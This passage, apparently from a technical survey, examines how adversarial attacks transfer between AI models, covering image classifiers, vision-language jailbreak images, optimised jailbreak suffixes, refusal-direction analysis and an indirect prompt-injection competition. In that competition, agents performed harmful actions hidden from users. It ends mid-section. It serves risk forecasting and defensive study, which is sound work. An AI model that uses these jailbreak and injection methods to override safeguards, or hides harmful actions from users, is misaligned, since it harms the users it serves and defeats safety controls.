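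Comparing the DeepSpeech result with the 92.6% word error rate of Nafez and colleagues doesn't show how much inherited weights matter, because the two studies also had different attack goals. The DeepSpeech study tested whether retrained models would output an exact sentence, while Nafez and colleagues counted any error by fine-tuned models. Separating the two influences would require testing both goals on both kinds of relative. *The Faults in our ASRs* does suggest that inheritance matters. It notes that one earlier attack transferred from Kaldi, a public recogniser, to the commercial iFlytek, and guesses that iFlytek had fine-tuned a version of Kaldi.

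A reasonable forecast is that an untargeted attack on an image classifier will transfer to a retrained version around two thirds of the time. For an attack meant to make a speech recogniser transcribe an exact sentence, the forecast transfer rate to a retrained version should be close to zero, unless the sentence is close to what the speaker really said or the attack is built to survive distortion.

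### Using transfer to identify a model's descendants

If an attack works on a model's descendants but not on other models, its success against a model is evidence that the model is one of those descendants. A developer could use such attacks to check whether a competitor's product derives from its own model, and a security team could use them to fill in a missing lineage entry in the inventory.

An attack can't identify a model's relatives if it also transfers well to unrelated models. The prompts tuned to Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked on 38% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B, but also on 24% of requests to the unrelated descendants of DeepSeek's model. The tester has to try each candidate input on a range of unrelated models first and keep only the inputs that fail on them.

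Suppose the tester has 20 such inputs, each with a 40% chance of working on a descendant and a 2% chance of working on an unrelated model, and calls a model a descendant if at least three work. If the inputs succeed or fail independently, the tester will correctly identify a descendant 99.6% of the time and mistake an unrelated model for a descendant 0.7% of the time. With unselected inputs that have a 20% chance of working on an unrelated model, the same rule would lead to that mistake 79% of the time.

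Real inputs tuned to the same model are likely to succeed or fail together, so the true error rates will be higher. Finding out how much higher requires running the whole set on models of known origin, including retrained versions of the same model and other sizes from the same family.

If attacks built on a base model fail against another model, that is weak evidence that the second model is not a descendant of the first. Nafez and colleagues hardened models that all descended directly from one base, and their full defence reduced the average word error rate under attacks built on that base from 92.6% to 27.8%. The rate on unaltered speech was 18.9%. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could train it in the same way.

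## Systems that share one component

A company can build a chatbot that reads pictures by joining a public image encoder, such as CLIP, to a public language model with a small adapter of its own. Another company may choose the same encoder and a different language model. The two products then contain identical copies of the encoder, even though neither product is derived from the other. To estimate how far an attack transfers between them, a forecaster needs to know where the attack enters the system and whether the encoder lies on the path from there to the output.

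### Following an attack through the system

In such a system, the encoder processes a picture first, and the adapter converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. The user's text goes directly to the language model, which generates an answer from both inputs. A filter may check the answer before the user sees it.

| Attack enters as | Shared part | Place on the path |
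|---|---|---|
| Image | Encoder | At the start, so both systems may begin with the same error |
| Image | Language model | After an encoder and an adapter that may both differ |
| Text | Language model | At the start |
| Text | Encoder | Not on the path |
| Image or text | Output filter | At the end |

The systems may also share a filter. If a forbidden answer got past it on the source system, a similar answer will probably get past it on the target.

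The attack succeeds only if every stage on its path passes the error on. Suppose a tester has altered 1,000 images to produce a forbidden answer, tuning them to a source system that uses the same encoder as the target. The counts below are invented.

| Stage of the target | Images arriving with the error intact | Images on which the stage passes it on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
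| Adapter | 900 | 720 | 0.8 |
| Language model | 720 | 360 | 0.5 |
| Filter | 360 | 144 | 0.4 |

The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144, or about 14%. The encoder's chance is below 1 even though the encoders are identical, because the systems may resize or crop a picture differently before encoding it.

Each chance in the last column is conditional on the error having survived the earlier stages. Using unconditional rates can make the product too low or too high. Over all 1,000 images, the language model writes a forbidden answer 36% of the time. Putting 0.36 in the chain instead of 0.5 gives 10%, which is too low because it counts the losses at the encoder and adapter twice. If the filter passes 99% of the answers it checks in a normal week, nearly all of them harmless, then using 0.99 instead of 0.4 gives 36%, which is too high. To find the filter's conditional rate, the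 tester has to collect forbidden answers and count how many the filter passes.

The chain also helps when a developer replaces a component. A new filter that stops 90% of forbidden answers lowers the final conditional probability to 0.1 and the total probability to 3.6%. The effect of a new encoder is harder to predict because it changes the input to every later stage, so the old conditional probabilities no longer apply.

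In real systems, an error in one stage does not always affect the next. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a study of attacks tuned to an encoder alone, reports that the regions of a picture an encoder emphasises differ from those that LLaVA, an open image-reading model, relies on while writing its answer, so an alteration can mislead the encoder without changing what the system writes. The study also reports that different encoders emphasise different regions of the same picture, so an alteration tuned to one may miss the regions that matter to another.

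### Adversarial images that worked only on their sources

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, on more than 40 open image-reading models. They found almost no transfer, even though an adversarial image might be expected to transfer between two systems with the same encoder, where the error starts. Their standard was demanding, since one picture had to work for many different requests and the answers had to be of practical use to somebody with harmful aims. The language model Claude 3 Opus rated each answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score between 0 and 100%.

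The researchers tuned pictures to 30 models, one model at a time. A picture always worked on the model it was tuned to and had little or no effect on any other. This held whether or not the source and target shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. The researchers then tuned pictures to eight models at once, using three groups of eight. Each picture worked on all eight of its sources and on no model outside the group.

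Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models, which started from the same weights in every part, including the adapter, and differed in one detail of later training. The pictures scored about 87.5% on their source model.

| How the target's training differed | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | About 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
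| Adapter trained alone first, then together with the language model | No transfer |

If the source also scored about 15% before the attack, the picture had between a third and three fifths as much effect on the targets with additional data as it had on the source. These are average scores, so they don't show how often the attack succeeded. The researchers also tuned pictures to eight near-identical models together, which raised the score on the target almost to the level of a direct attack. These pictures still didn't transfer to the model whose adapter had first been trained alone.

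That exception suggests that the adapter affects transfer. An adapter trained alone for a while, with the language model's weights fixed, reaches a different solution from one trained together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong sign that how an image's numerical representation enters the language model is critical for transfer. Two systems can therefore start from the same three components and still share almost no image jailbreaks.

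They also suggest that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of ways to add 20 word fragments to a request has about 100 digits, while the number of possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly two million digits. With so many pictures to choose from, an optimiser can easily find one that exploits quirks specific to the one model, or the eight, it was tuned on. This would explain why tuning a picture to eight models took about as many steps as tuning it to one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the source model, and claims that its own image jailbreaks do transfer.

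### Two networks with the same function and rotated representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation. They distinguish input-space attacks, which alter data that every model receives in the same form, from representation-space attacks, which alter one model's internal numbers. They argue that input-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal numbers in a similar way.

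A small example shows why the arrangement of a network's internal information matters. Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, a and b, and outputs a. A twin network stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as −b and a, and outputs its second number, which is also a. The two networks give the same output for every input, so changing the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first internal number in each network raises the original's output by 1 and leaves the twin's unchanged.

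The general case works in the same way. Let φ(x) be the list of H internal numbers that a network computes for the input x, and let w be the weights with which it combines them into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The twin stores these numbers after a rotation (or reflection) of the H-dimensional space, written Q⁻¹, and adjusts its weights to match:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The rotation and the adjustment cancel out, so the outputs are equal:

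f̃(x) = Qᵀw · Q⁻¹φ(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The functions f̃ and f agree on every input, so f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ) for any alteration δ, and an input-space attack transfers perfectly.

Now let the attacker add a list of numbers r to the internal representation instead. The source's output changes by w · r, and the twin's by w̃ · r, which equals w · Qr. If r may have length ε at most, the best attack on the source points along w:

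r = ε · w / ‖w‖

It changes the source's output by ε‖w‖ and the twin's by ε(w · Qw) / ‖w‖. Dividing the twin's change by the source's gives the fraction of the effect that survives:

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cosine of the angle between w and Qw

If the rotation is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. The attack then does no better on the twin than random noise of the same length. The average of R is zero, and half the time R is negative, which means that the attack pushes the twin's output the wrong way for the attacker. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is close to √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, the width of several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested, that is about 1.2%. They also prove a limit on the chance of a large effect:

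chance that |R| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

In practice, separately trained models compute somewhat different functions, so input-space attacks transfer imperfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models' internal differences are more complicated than a random rotation.

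Applying the result to images also requires an extra step. An adversarial image consists of pixels, which every image-reading model receives in the same form, so it is strictly an input-space attack. By the proof, if two such models computed the same function, every adversarial image would transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues treat images as representation-space attacks because the language model was built to read text and receives an image only as internal numbers from the adapter. That is a reasonable description of adapter-based models, but the proof doesn't cover this analogy. When two systems share a language model, the difficulty is almost the reverse of the one in the proof. The language model interprets the same numbers in much the same way in both systems, but the two adapters turn the same pixels into different numbers.

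### Testing the distinction

Gupta and colleagues first tested their idea on image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They then searched for a single alteration that would make a network assign all 20 images from one class to another chosen class. They applied the alteration either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers, and tuned it on one, three, five or seven of the networks.

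Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks, or slightly worse. When the activations were changed instead, the attack worked on the source networks but had much less effect on the others. Allowing larger changes to the activations strengthened the attack only on the source networks, and adding more source networks didn't improve transfer either. Changes at the earliest of the four layers occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't yet diverged much there.

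The limits on the alterations ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, even 0.25 is about eight times the limit in the deepfake detector study, and a change of 1.0 can replace the whole picture. It is therefore unsurprising that the pixel attacks transferred well. The failure of the internal attacks is more informative, because the networks shared their design, data and training settings.

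For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers placed before a request, where the model would normally receive the numbers for words. Nobody can type one, so an attacker can't use it against a hosted chatbot, but a researcher can use it to attack a model's internal numbers directly. The team tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in three groups of matching width. They tuned each soft prompt to make one model comply with harmful requests, then tried it on the others in the group. Nearly all the soft prompts, including those that worked well on their source model, failed on the other models.

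The attack's success on the source model varied widely across five repetitions. Gupta and colleagues didn't run an ordinary text attack on the same eight models. Instead, they compare their result with a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, which used other models, so this comparison of text with soft prompts is less controlled than the classifier comparison of pixels with internal numbers.

Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model of about 3 billion weights separately on three datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts tuned on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on their source, even when the two had been fine-tuned on different data. The versions' internal vectors for the same text were nearly parallel, with an average cosine above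 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. This fits the rotation argument, since light fine-tuning leaves a model's internal arrangement almost unchanged. But the versions also shared nearly all their weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar internal arrangement from that of common origin.

Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the representations of separately developed models become more alike as the models get larger. If so, attacks of this kind may transfer better between future models than between these.

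### Text attacks on image-reading models

The clearest test of the path rule used 16 image-reading models from Prismatic, a public collection that combines several encoders with several language models. Gupta and colleagues tuned a short text on two models at once so that adding it to a harmful request would make both comply. They then tried the text on the other 14 models, and repeated the procedure for eight different pairs.

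The text attacks transferred unevenly, with a single attack succeeding on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when the target had the same language model as the sources, while a shared vision component made little or no visible difference. A shared backbone raises transfer between single classifiers, but these text attacks never passed through the shared vision component.

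The researchers gave the models no images in this test, so the encoder and adapter had nothing to process. These components could have influenced the result only indirectly, because the developers had trained each language model together with a particular vision part. The test was therefore almost certain to find no effect from the vision part, and it does not show whether a shared encoder helps an image attack. The effect of the shared language model is more interesting, but the evidence for it is a visible pattern in the results, which Gupta and colleagues describe only as "some indication". They made no matched comparison like the one in the detector study.

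They then looked for the point at which image jailbreaks stop transferring by comparing the models' activations at several stages on 100 ordinary pictures. Immediately after the adapter, no two models had similar activations for the same picture, as measured by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language model, activations were highly similar again among models that shared a language model. They then bypassed the encoder and adapter and optimized the language model's input embeddings directly, and these attacks did transfer to other models.

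Gupta and colleagues conclude that the adapter prevents image jailbreaks from transferring. Puzzlingly, they also write that such attacks transfer when the models' adapter outputs are sufficiently alike, although no pair had similar outputs by cosine similarity. A likely explanation is that two kinds of similarity are involved. The cosine measurements compared the adapters' outputs for an ordinary picture, but the success of an attack inserted after the adapter depends on how the language model processes its input. Language models fine-tuned from the same base should process that input similarly. The result would then have the same cause as the transfer of soft prompts between the 13 Llama versions. It is of little use to an outside attacker, who can submit only pixels and must rely on the target's own adapter to produce the language model's input.

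Adapters can't explain every failure to transfer. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked the Chameleon models, which have no adapter of this kind and turn pictures into tokens, the same sort of units they use for text. With their images, they obtained harmful information for 72.5% of prompts on the models they attacked, but Gupta and colleagues describe the transfer between models in that study as poor. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such models, but they note that most of the largest commercial models process images natively instead of through an added adapter. The evidence about adapters is therefore most useful for products built from open components.

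### Why other researchers report that images do transfer

Several studies have reported adversarial images that work on systems whose weights the attacker never saw. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts a 2023 test in which altered images made Google's chatbot Bard misdescribe a picture 22% of the time. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) also reports transfer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. These attacks had different goals from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

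Gupta and colleagues list ways the successful attacks differed. Some put the harmful message in the visible content of the image. Others aimed for toxic language in general, which is easier to produce than useful answers to forbidden requests. Hu and colleagues tuned their images to particular targets and didn't require one image to work for every request. Gupta and colleagues leave open which difference matters most.

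The chain of stages suggests why a shared encoder should help most when the attacker's goal is a false description. If the attacker only wants a picture of a dog described as a cat, the encoder's error is almost enough, because the language model relies on the encoder's output and the answer contains nothing forbidden for a filter to block. For a jailbreak, the encoder's output must also override the language model's refusals, and the answer must then get past any filter.

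Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, provide evidence that false descriptions depend mainly on the encoder. They built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked each directly, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, their strongest attack lowered the average caption score from 100 to about 1, and accuracy on questions about images from 55% to zero. When they used an encoder of the same size that had been hardened during pretraining, and trained the rest of the system as usual, the caption score under the same attack was 42 and accuracy was 26%.

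Hardening the later stages alone didn't work. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary encoder and trained the adapter and language model on adversarial images, performance under the strongest attack fell to zero on both tasks, and the score for captions of unaltered images dropped from 100 to 55. The later stages evidently couldn't correct the encoder's error. These were direct attacks, so they don't measure transfer, but they imply that an attack with this goal is likely to get through the adapter and language model once it has fooled the encoder.

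Two systems with the same encoder can still differ greatly in risk if only one preprocesses its inputs by adding noise. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before it reached the ordinary encoder, which restored performance under attack to levels comparable with the hardened systems. The noise helped even when the attacker knew about it and averaged over many noisy versions, but not when the attacker could adapt fully to the defence.

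*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that use images to get round a price limit, and includes a preliminary test of how well these images transfer between encoders. Images tuned to a CLIP encoder succeeded 82% of the time on that encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, a larger relative, and 45% and 39% on SigLIP and InternViT, which are outside the CLIP family. The attack therefore kept between about half and two thirds of its success rate when the encoder changed. The paper gives rounded figures and describes them as indicative, so they can support a rough first guess but not a precise forecast.

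The same study tested its images on GPT-4o and varied the number of source models. Images tuned to Qwen-VL alone succeeded 13% of the time, images tuned to LLaVA alone 16%, and images tuned to both 41%. An attacker who submitted both single-source versions of each image would succeed at most 29% of the time, and only if the two versions never succeeded on the same image. Adding two more source models raised the rate only from 41% to 45%.

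Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, saw no gain from eight sources unless they were nearly identical to the target. Whether more sources help therefore depends on the goal. Several models with related encoders may make the same mistake about what a picture shows, and tuning the input to all of them favours alterations that cause that mistake. Overriding refusals seems to depend much more on the details of one system, so extra sources help only if they share those details.

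Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes. In a 2024 paper, Niu and colleagues claimed to have found image jailbreaks that transfer. They counted every answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, and they gave no success rates without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the paper and found that its success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, roughly matched the rate on their own models with no attack. They also gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without any picture and got nearly the same harmful answer. Some of the reported transfer may therefore have been compliance that would have happened without the attack.

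A forecaster should expect a universal image jailbreak from a single source to leave the target's rate close to its rate without an attack, unless the two systems are nearly identical throughout, including the adapter. A shared encoder justifies a much higher forecast for an attack that only has to cause a false description, probably not far below the direct rate if preprocessing also matches. This applies only if both developers left the encoder's weights unchanged. *VEAttack* (2025) found that attacks tuned to the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rarely worked on other models, and suggests that the developers had adapted these encoders so heavily that they no longer represented images in a comparable way. An inventory should therefore record both the encoder's name and whether a developer continued to train it.

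## Distant relatives built independently

Models that two developers train separately from scratch share no weights and often have different architectures. Attacks still transfer between such models, though the share of adversarial inputs that transfer ranges from almost none to most. The models usually do similar jobs and have learned from overlapping data, since any developer can collect the same public photographs and web pages. But similar data don't guarantee transfer, as Stevinson and colleagues showed with their artificial networks.

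A model may also copy some of a competitor's weaknesses, as a distilled copy does, if its developer trains it on answers from the competitor's model or on web text that the competitor's model wrote. There seem to be no measurements of how much of the transfer between different developers' models this explains. Developers have little reason to disclose such training, so in most inventories the entry for it will have to stay "unknown".

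Even when the source model and images stay the same, the transfer rate depends heavily on the target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a common many-step attack tuned to a ResNet-50 succeeded on 37% to 58% of images against three other convolutional networks, but on only 14.5% to 28% against four Transformers. A later attack, using the same source model and under the same limit, reached 82% to 85% on the convolutional networks and 46% to 73% on the Transformers. The order of the targets was almost the same for both attacks. A forecaster with measurements for only one attack can therefore use its ranking of targets to predict another attack's results with more confidence than its rates.

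### Sources trained to resist attack

The ResNet-50 in that benchmark had ordinary training. *Defense That Attacks* compares ordinarily trained sources with sources hardened by adversarial training. It covers 36 image classifiers (29 convolutional networks and 7 Transformers), each in an ordinary and a hardened version. Testing every pair of the 72 models would have taken too much compute, so the study used four small designs as sources and eight mostly larger ones as targets. Including both versions of each design gives 8 sources and 16 targets, or 128 pairs.

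They used each source to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. They then recorded each target's accuracy on the altered photographs, so a lower figure means more transfer. The raw figures are hard to compare because hardened models are less accurate even on the original photographs. The last column below therefore gives the share of its original accuracy that the average target lost. This share is close to the transfer rate as long as few alterations correct a mistake the target made on the original photograph.

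| Source | Target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under transferred attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Hardened | Hardened | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarial inputs made with hardened sources caused somewhat more errors in ordinary targets and far more in hardened ones. Each source design was tested against 16 targets, giving 64 comparisons in total between hardened and ordinary versions. The hardened version caused more errors in 59 of them. In three of the five exceptions, the source and target came from one family and the target was ordinary, as the next table of target accuracies shows. In the other two, the versions differed by less than 1.5 points.

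| Source and ordinary target | Ordinary source | Hardened source |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3-Large | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Three convolutional sources to ViT-Base (average) | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| ViT-Tiny to seven convolutional targets (average) | 41.1% | 34.3% |

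A forecast based only on architecture can therefore rank threats in the wrong order. The hardened ViT-Base kept 48% accuracy against attacks from the ordinary version of ViT-Tiny, the only Transformer among the sources, but only 17% to 22% against attacks from the hardened convolutional networks. For an ordinary DenseNet201, architecture would have correctly predicted the greatest threat, because the ordinary DenseNet121 was the strongest of all eight sources.

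A shared model family still affects transfer when both models are hardened. Adversarial inputs made on the hardened ViT-Tiny cut the hardened ViT-Base's accuracy to 6.9%, according to the paper's full table. The paper's running text gives 11.95% for this pair, but the table lists that figure for a DenseNet pair. An inventory should therefore record the defences of both the source and the target.

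*Defense That Attacks* attributes the effect to the features that hardened models use. It estimates how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the hardened DenseNet121 relied mainly on the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. More models rely on the bird's shape than on the same details of texture, so an alteration that disrupts the shape should fool more of them. A few pictures aren't enough to establish this explanation, but it agrees with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that adversarial inputs transfer best from source models with few peculiarities.

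The models were only lightly hardened. They were trained against changes of at most 2/255, an eighth of the limit in the transfer test, and a direct attack at 5/255 reduced the eight hardened targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy. The same targets kept 48% accuracy against attacks from ordinary sources at 16/255 because the attacks transferred poorly, not because the targets were truly resistant. A team that tests a hardened model only with inputs from ordinary public models will therefore overrate it. This design can't show whether heavily hardened models are equally strong sources. Seven of the eight target designs were also larger than every source, so the results provide little evidence about attacks from large models on small ones.

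### Attacks tuned to several sources

An attacker who doesn't know the target can tune one input to several source models at once, usually by raising their average loss. This differs from the best-of-many attack on the deepfake detectors, in which each altered image was tuned to a single source model and the attack succeeded if any of the images fooled the target.

The earlier example of shared and private gradients shows why an input built from several independent sources tends to transfer further. Each model's gradient had a shared part of length 3 and a private part of length 4, and the cosine between two models was 0.36. If the attacker averages the gradients of four sources, the shared part keeps its length, but the private parts point in unrelated directions, so their average has length 4/√4 = 2. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient is then 9 / (3.61 ×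 5), or 0.50. With 16 sources it is 0.57. It can never exceed 0.6, because adding sources doesn't shrink the private part of the target's gradient.

Diversity matters because averaging works only if the sources are independent. Suppose the four sources belong to one family, and three quarters of each private part, measured by squared length, is a family trait that the target lacks. Averaging can't remove a trait that all four share, so it raises the cosine only from 0.36 to 0.38, and the attacker gains little over using one model.

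Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, develop a general theory by treating transfer as a form of generalisation. A trained model generalises if it does well on examples outside its training set. An adversarial input generalises if it fools models outside the set of sources, so here the sources take the place of the training examples. Let L_P(z) be the loss that an altered input z causes on average over all the models that training might have produced, and L_E(z) its average loss over the attacker's sources. The attacker wants a high L_P but can only measure L_E. The *transferability error* is the shortfall compared with z*, the best altered input within the limit:

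TE(z) = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

If z has the highest possible L_E, then z* can look better than z only to the extent that L_E misjudges one or both of them. This gives a bound:

TE(z) ≤ 2 × the largest gap between L_P and L_E on any input

Yao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error. This limit is lower when there are more source models and when those models are less complex and less dependent on one another. The main result assumes that the target comes from the same population of models as the sources. That assumption is doubtful for a target from another developer, although they also discuss an extension to different populations.

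They express diversity in a second way too. With a squared loss, the average loss over all models splits exactly into two terms, where f̄ is the average output of the models and y the correct one:

L_P(z) = (f̄ − y)² + variance of the models' outputs

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Disagreement among the models raises the average loss, but a higher loss need not mean more successful attacks. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a model is wrong when its output falls below 0. If every model outputs −0.2, the average loss is 1.44 and all of them are wrong. If half output −0.8 and half 0.4, the average output is still −0.2 and the loss rises to 1.80, but only half the models are wrong.

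Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 of them at a time as sources for an attack on a separate ResNet-18. Success rose consistently with the number of sources. The variance term was about a tenth of the loss in one set of tests and about a hundredth in another, and it sometimes fell as sources were added. The evidence that more sources help is therefore stronger than the evidence that diversity helps, at least when diversity is measured by variance.

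Wang and colleagues tested larger models, tuning the same basic attack either to the ResNet-50 alone or to four convolutional networks together.

| Transformer target | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |

Every rate more than doubled, although none of the sources was a Transformer. The transfer rate from a single source to a distant image classifier is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with several public models could achieve. Forecasts for image jailbreaks shouldn't use the same multiplier, because Schaeffer and colleagues found no such gain from eight sources.

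### Optimised text between language models

Forecasters should distinguish between two kinds of attack on language models. Some attackers optimise a string of odd text against a model's weights, which requires an open model. Others write prompts by hand and test them, which they can do with any hosted model.

*LARGO* (2025) reports how often optimised text transfers between one developer's models and across developers. Strings that had succeeded on Meta's Llama 2 13B worked on Llama 2 7B in 31.4% of cases, and strings from Microsoft's Phi 3 worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B in 13.3%. A shared developer may explain the difference, but each rate comes from a single pair of models, and the targets may not be equally easy to attack. The 31.4% rate is also not typical of models that share a family name, since the attack that Tan and colleagues tuned to 7B models almost never worked on fine-tunes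 of Llama 2 13B.

Transfer depends on direction here as well. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 100 strings for each of 100 forbidden requests on each of four open models. Strings tuned to Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than strings tuned to Qwen did on Llama. This comparison left out requests that the target answered without an attack.

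Their explanation uses a model's *refusal direction*, v, which is the average of its internal activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding v can make a model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it can make the model comply with a harmful one. If a is the model's activation for a request alone and a′ its activation once the string is added, the string's push is

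push = a · v − a′ · v

Strings with a larger push were more likely to transfer, and requests that started less far along v were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less, and only weakly predicted whether a string tuned to one would work on the other.

This may explain why chat models with no common origin can share a weakness. Safety training makes each of them separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a string that blurs the difference in one model may blur it in another. It would also explain the asymmetry if a string needs a larger push to succeed on a model that is harder to attack. However, the detailed statistics come from transfer between requests on the same model, and the illustrated comparison between models covers only Llama and Qwen.

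There seems to be no public table showing how optimised text transfers between current commercial models, by source and target. Outsiders can't produce a complete one, because using a closed model as the source requires its weights, which they lack. They can measure transfer from open models to closed ones, as *Snare* (2026) did with three open sources. Of the three, text optimised on Llama-3-8B transferred best to other architectures.

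### Prompts written by people

Public competitions provide much better data on handwritten prompts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts.

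The organisers then selected 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each once on every model that could accept it as input. The results depended strongly on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
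| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on other models about as often as they might work if repeated on Opus itself. Attacks that had beaten only a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. This resembles the result for hardened image classifiers, but it may have a simpler cause, which is that only the strongest prompts get past a robust model.

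The Opus row also rests on just 44 attacks. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model. In the other rows, a prompt's recorded source may not be the only model that shaped it, because participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate measured transfer.

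The average success rate for each target includes attacks that originally worked on that same target. For Opus, the average was 2.5%, or about 67 successes. If at least half of the 44 attacks that originally worked on Opus worked again, at least 22 of the successes were not transfer, and the rate for attacks from other models was at most about 1.7%.

The competition gives some support to the idea that attacks transfer better within one developer's models. Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model whose attacks succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time, and both come from Anthropic. But attacks from Haiku 4.5, also an Anthropic model, did not exceed 10%. Claude models were also the most robust overall, which may be the only reason their attacks transfer well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models, which also found high transfer between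 models from one provider, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and wider transfer from robust sources. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks on the same competition platform work across different models. Every model except Sonnet 4.5 fell below that range when its attacks were tried on Opus, so the range is a poor guide to any particular pair.

The 2026 study's organisers asked providers to switch off the filters that a deployed product may have, so all of these rates are for models without them. The agents also faced each attack only once, which makes the individual results noisy.

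Newer figures identify only the target model, not the source, so they don't measure transfer. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap between Sol and Luna is a reason not to use a developer's name as a measure of robustness. A transfer forecast for these models has to start from rates for the 2025 generation, which can soon be outdated. For example, the competition's attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

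## Testing a prediction with similarity scores and pilot measurements

A forecaster can start with transfer rates measured on other models, then test that estimate on the pair in question using similarity scores or a pilot measurement. Similarity scores compare how the two models process ordinary inputs, so they don't require running an attack. A pilot measurement runs a small number of attacks on the actual target and counts how many succeed. Similarity scores take little enough computation to use on dozens of possible source models, but studies have found conflicting results on how well they predict transfer. They are more useful for choosing which source models to test than as a substitute for testing.

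### Three scores and their blind spots

A tester who has the weights of both models can compute the cosine between their gradients, which is the gradient alignment in the first-order estimate:

gradient cosine = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖ · ‖g_t‖)

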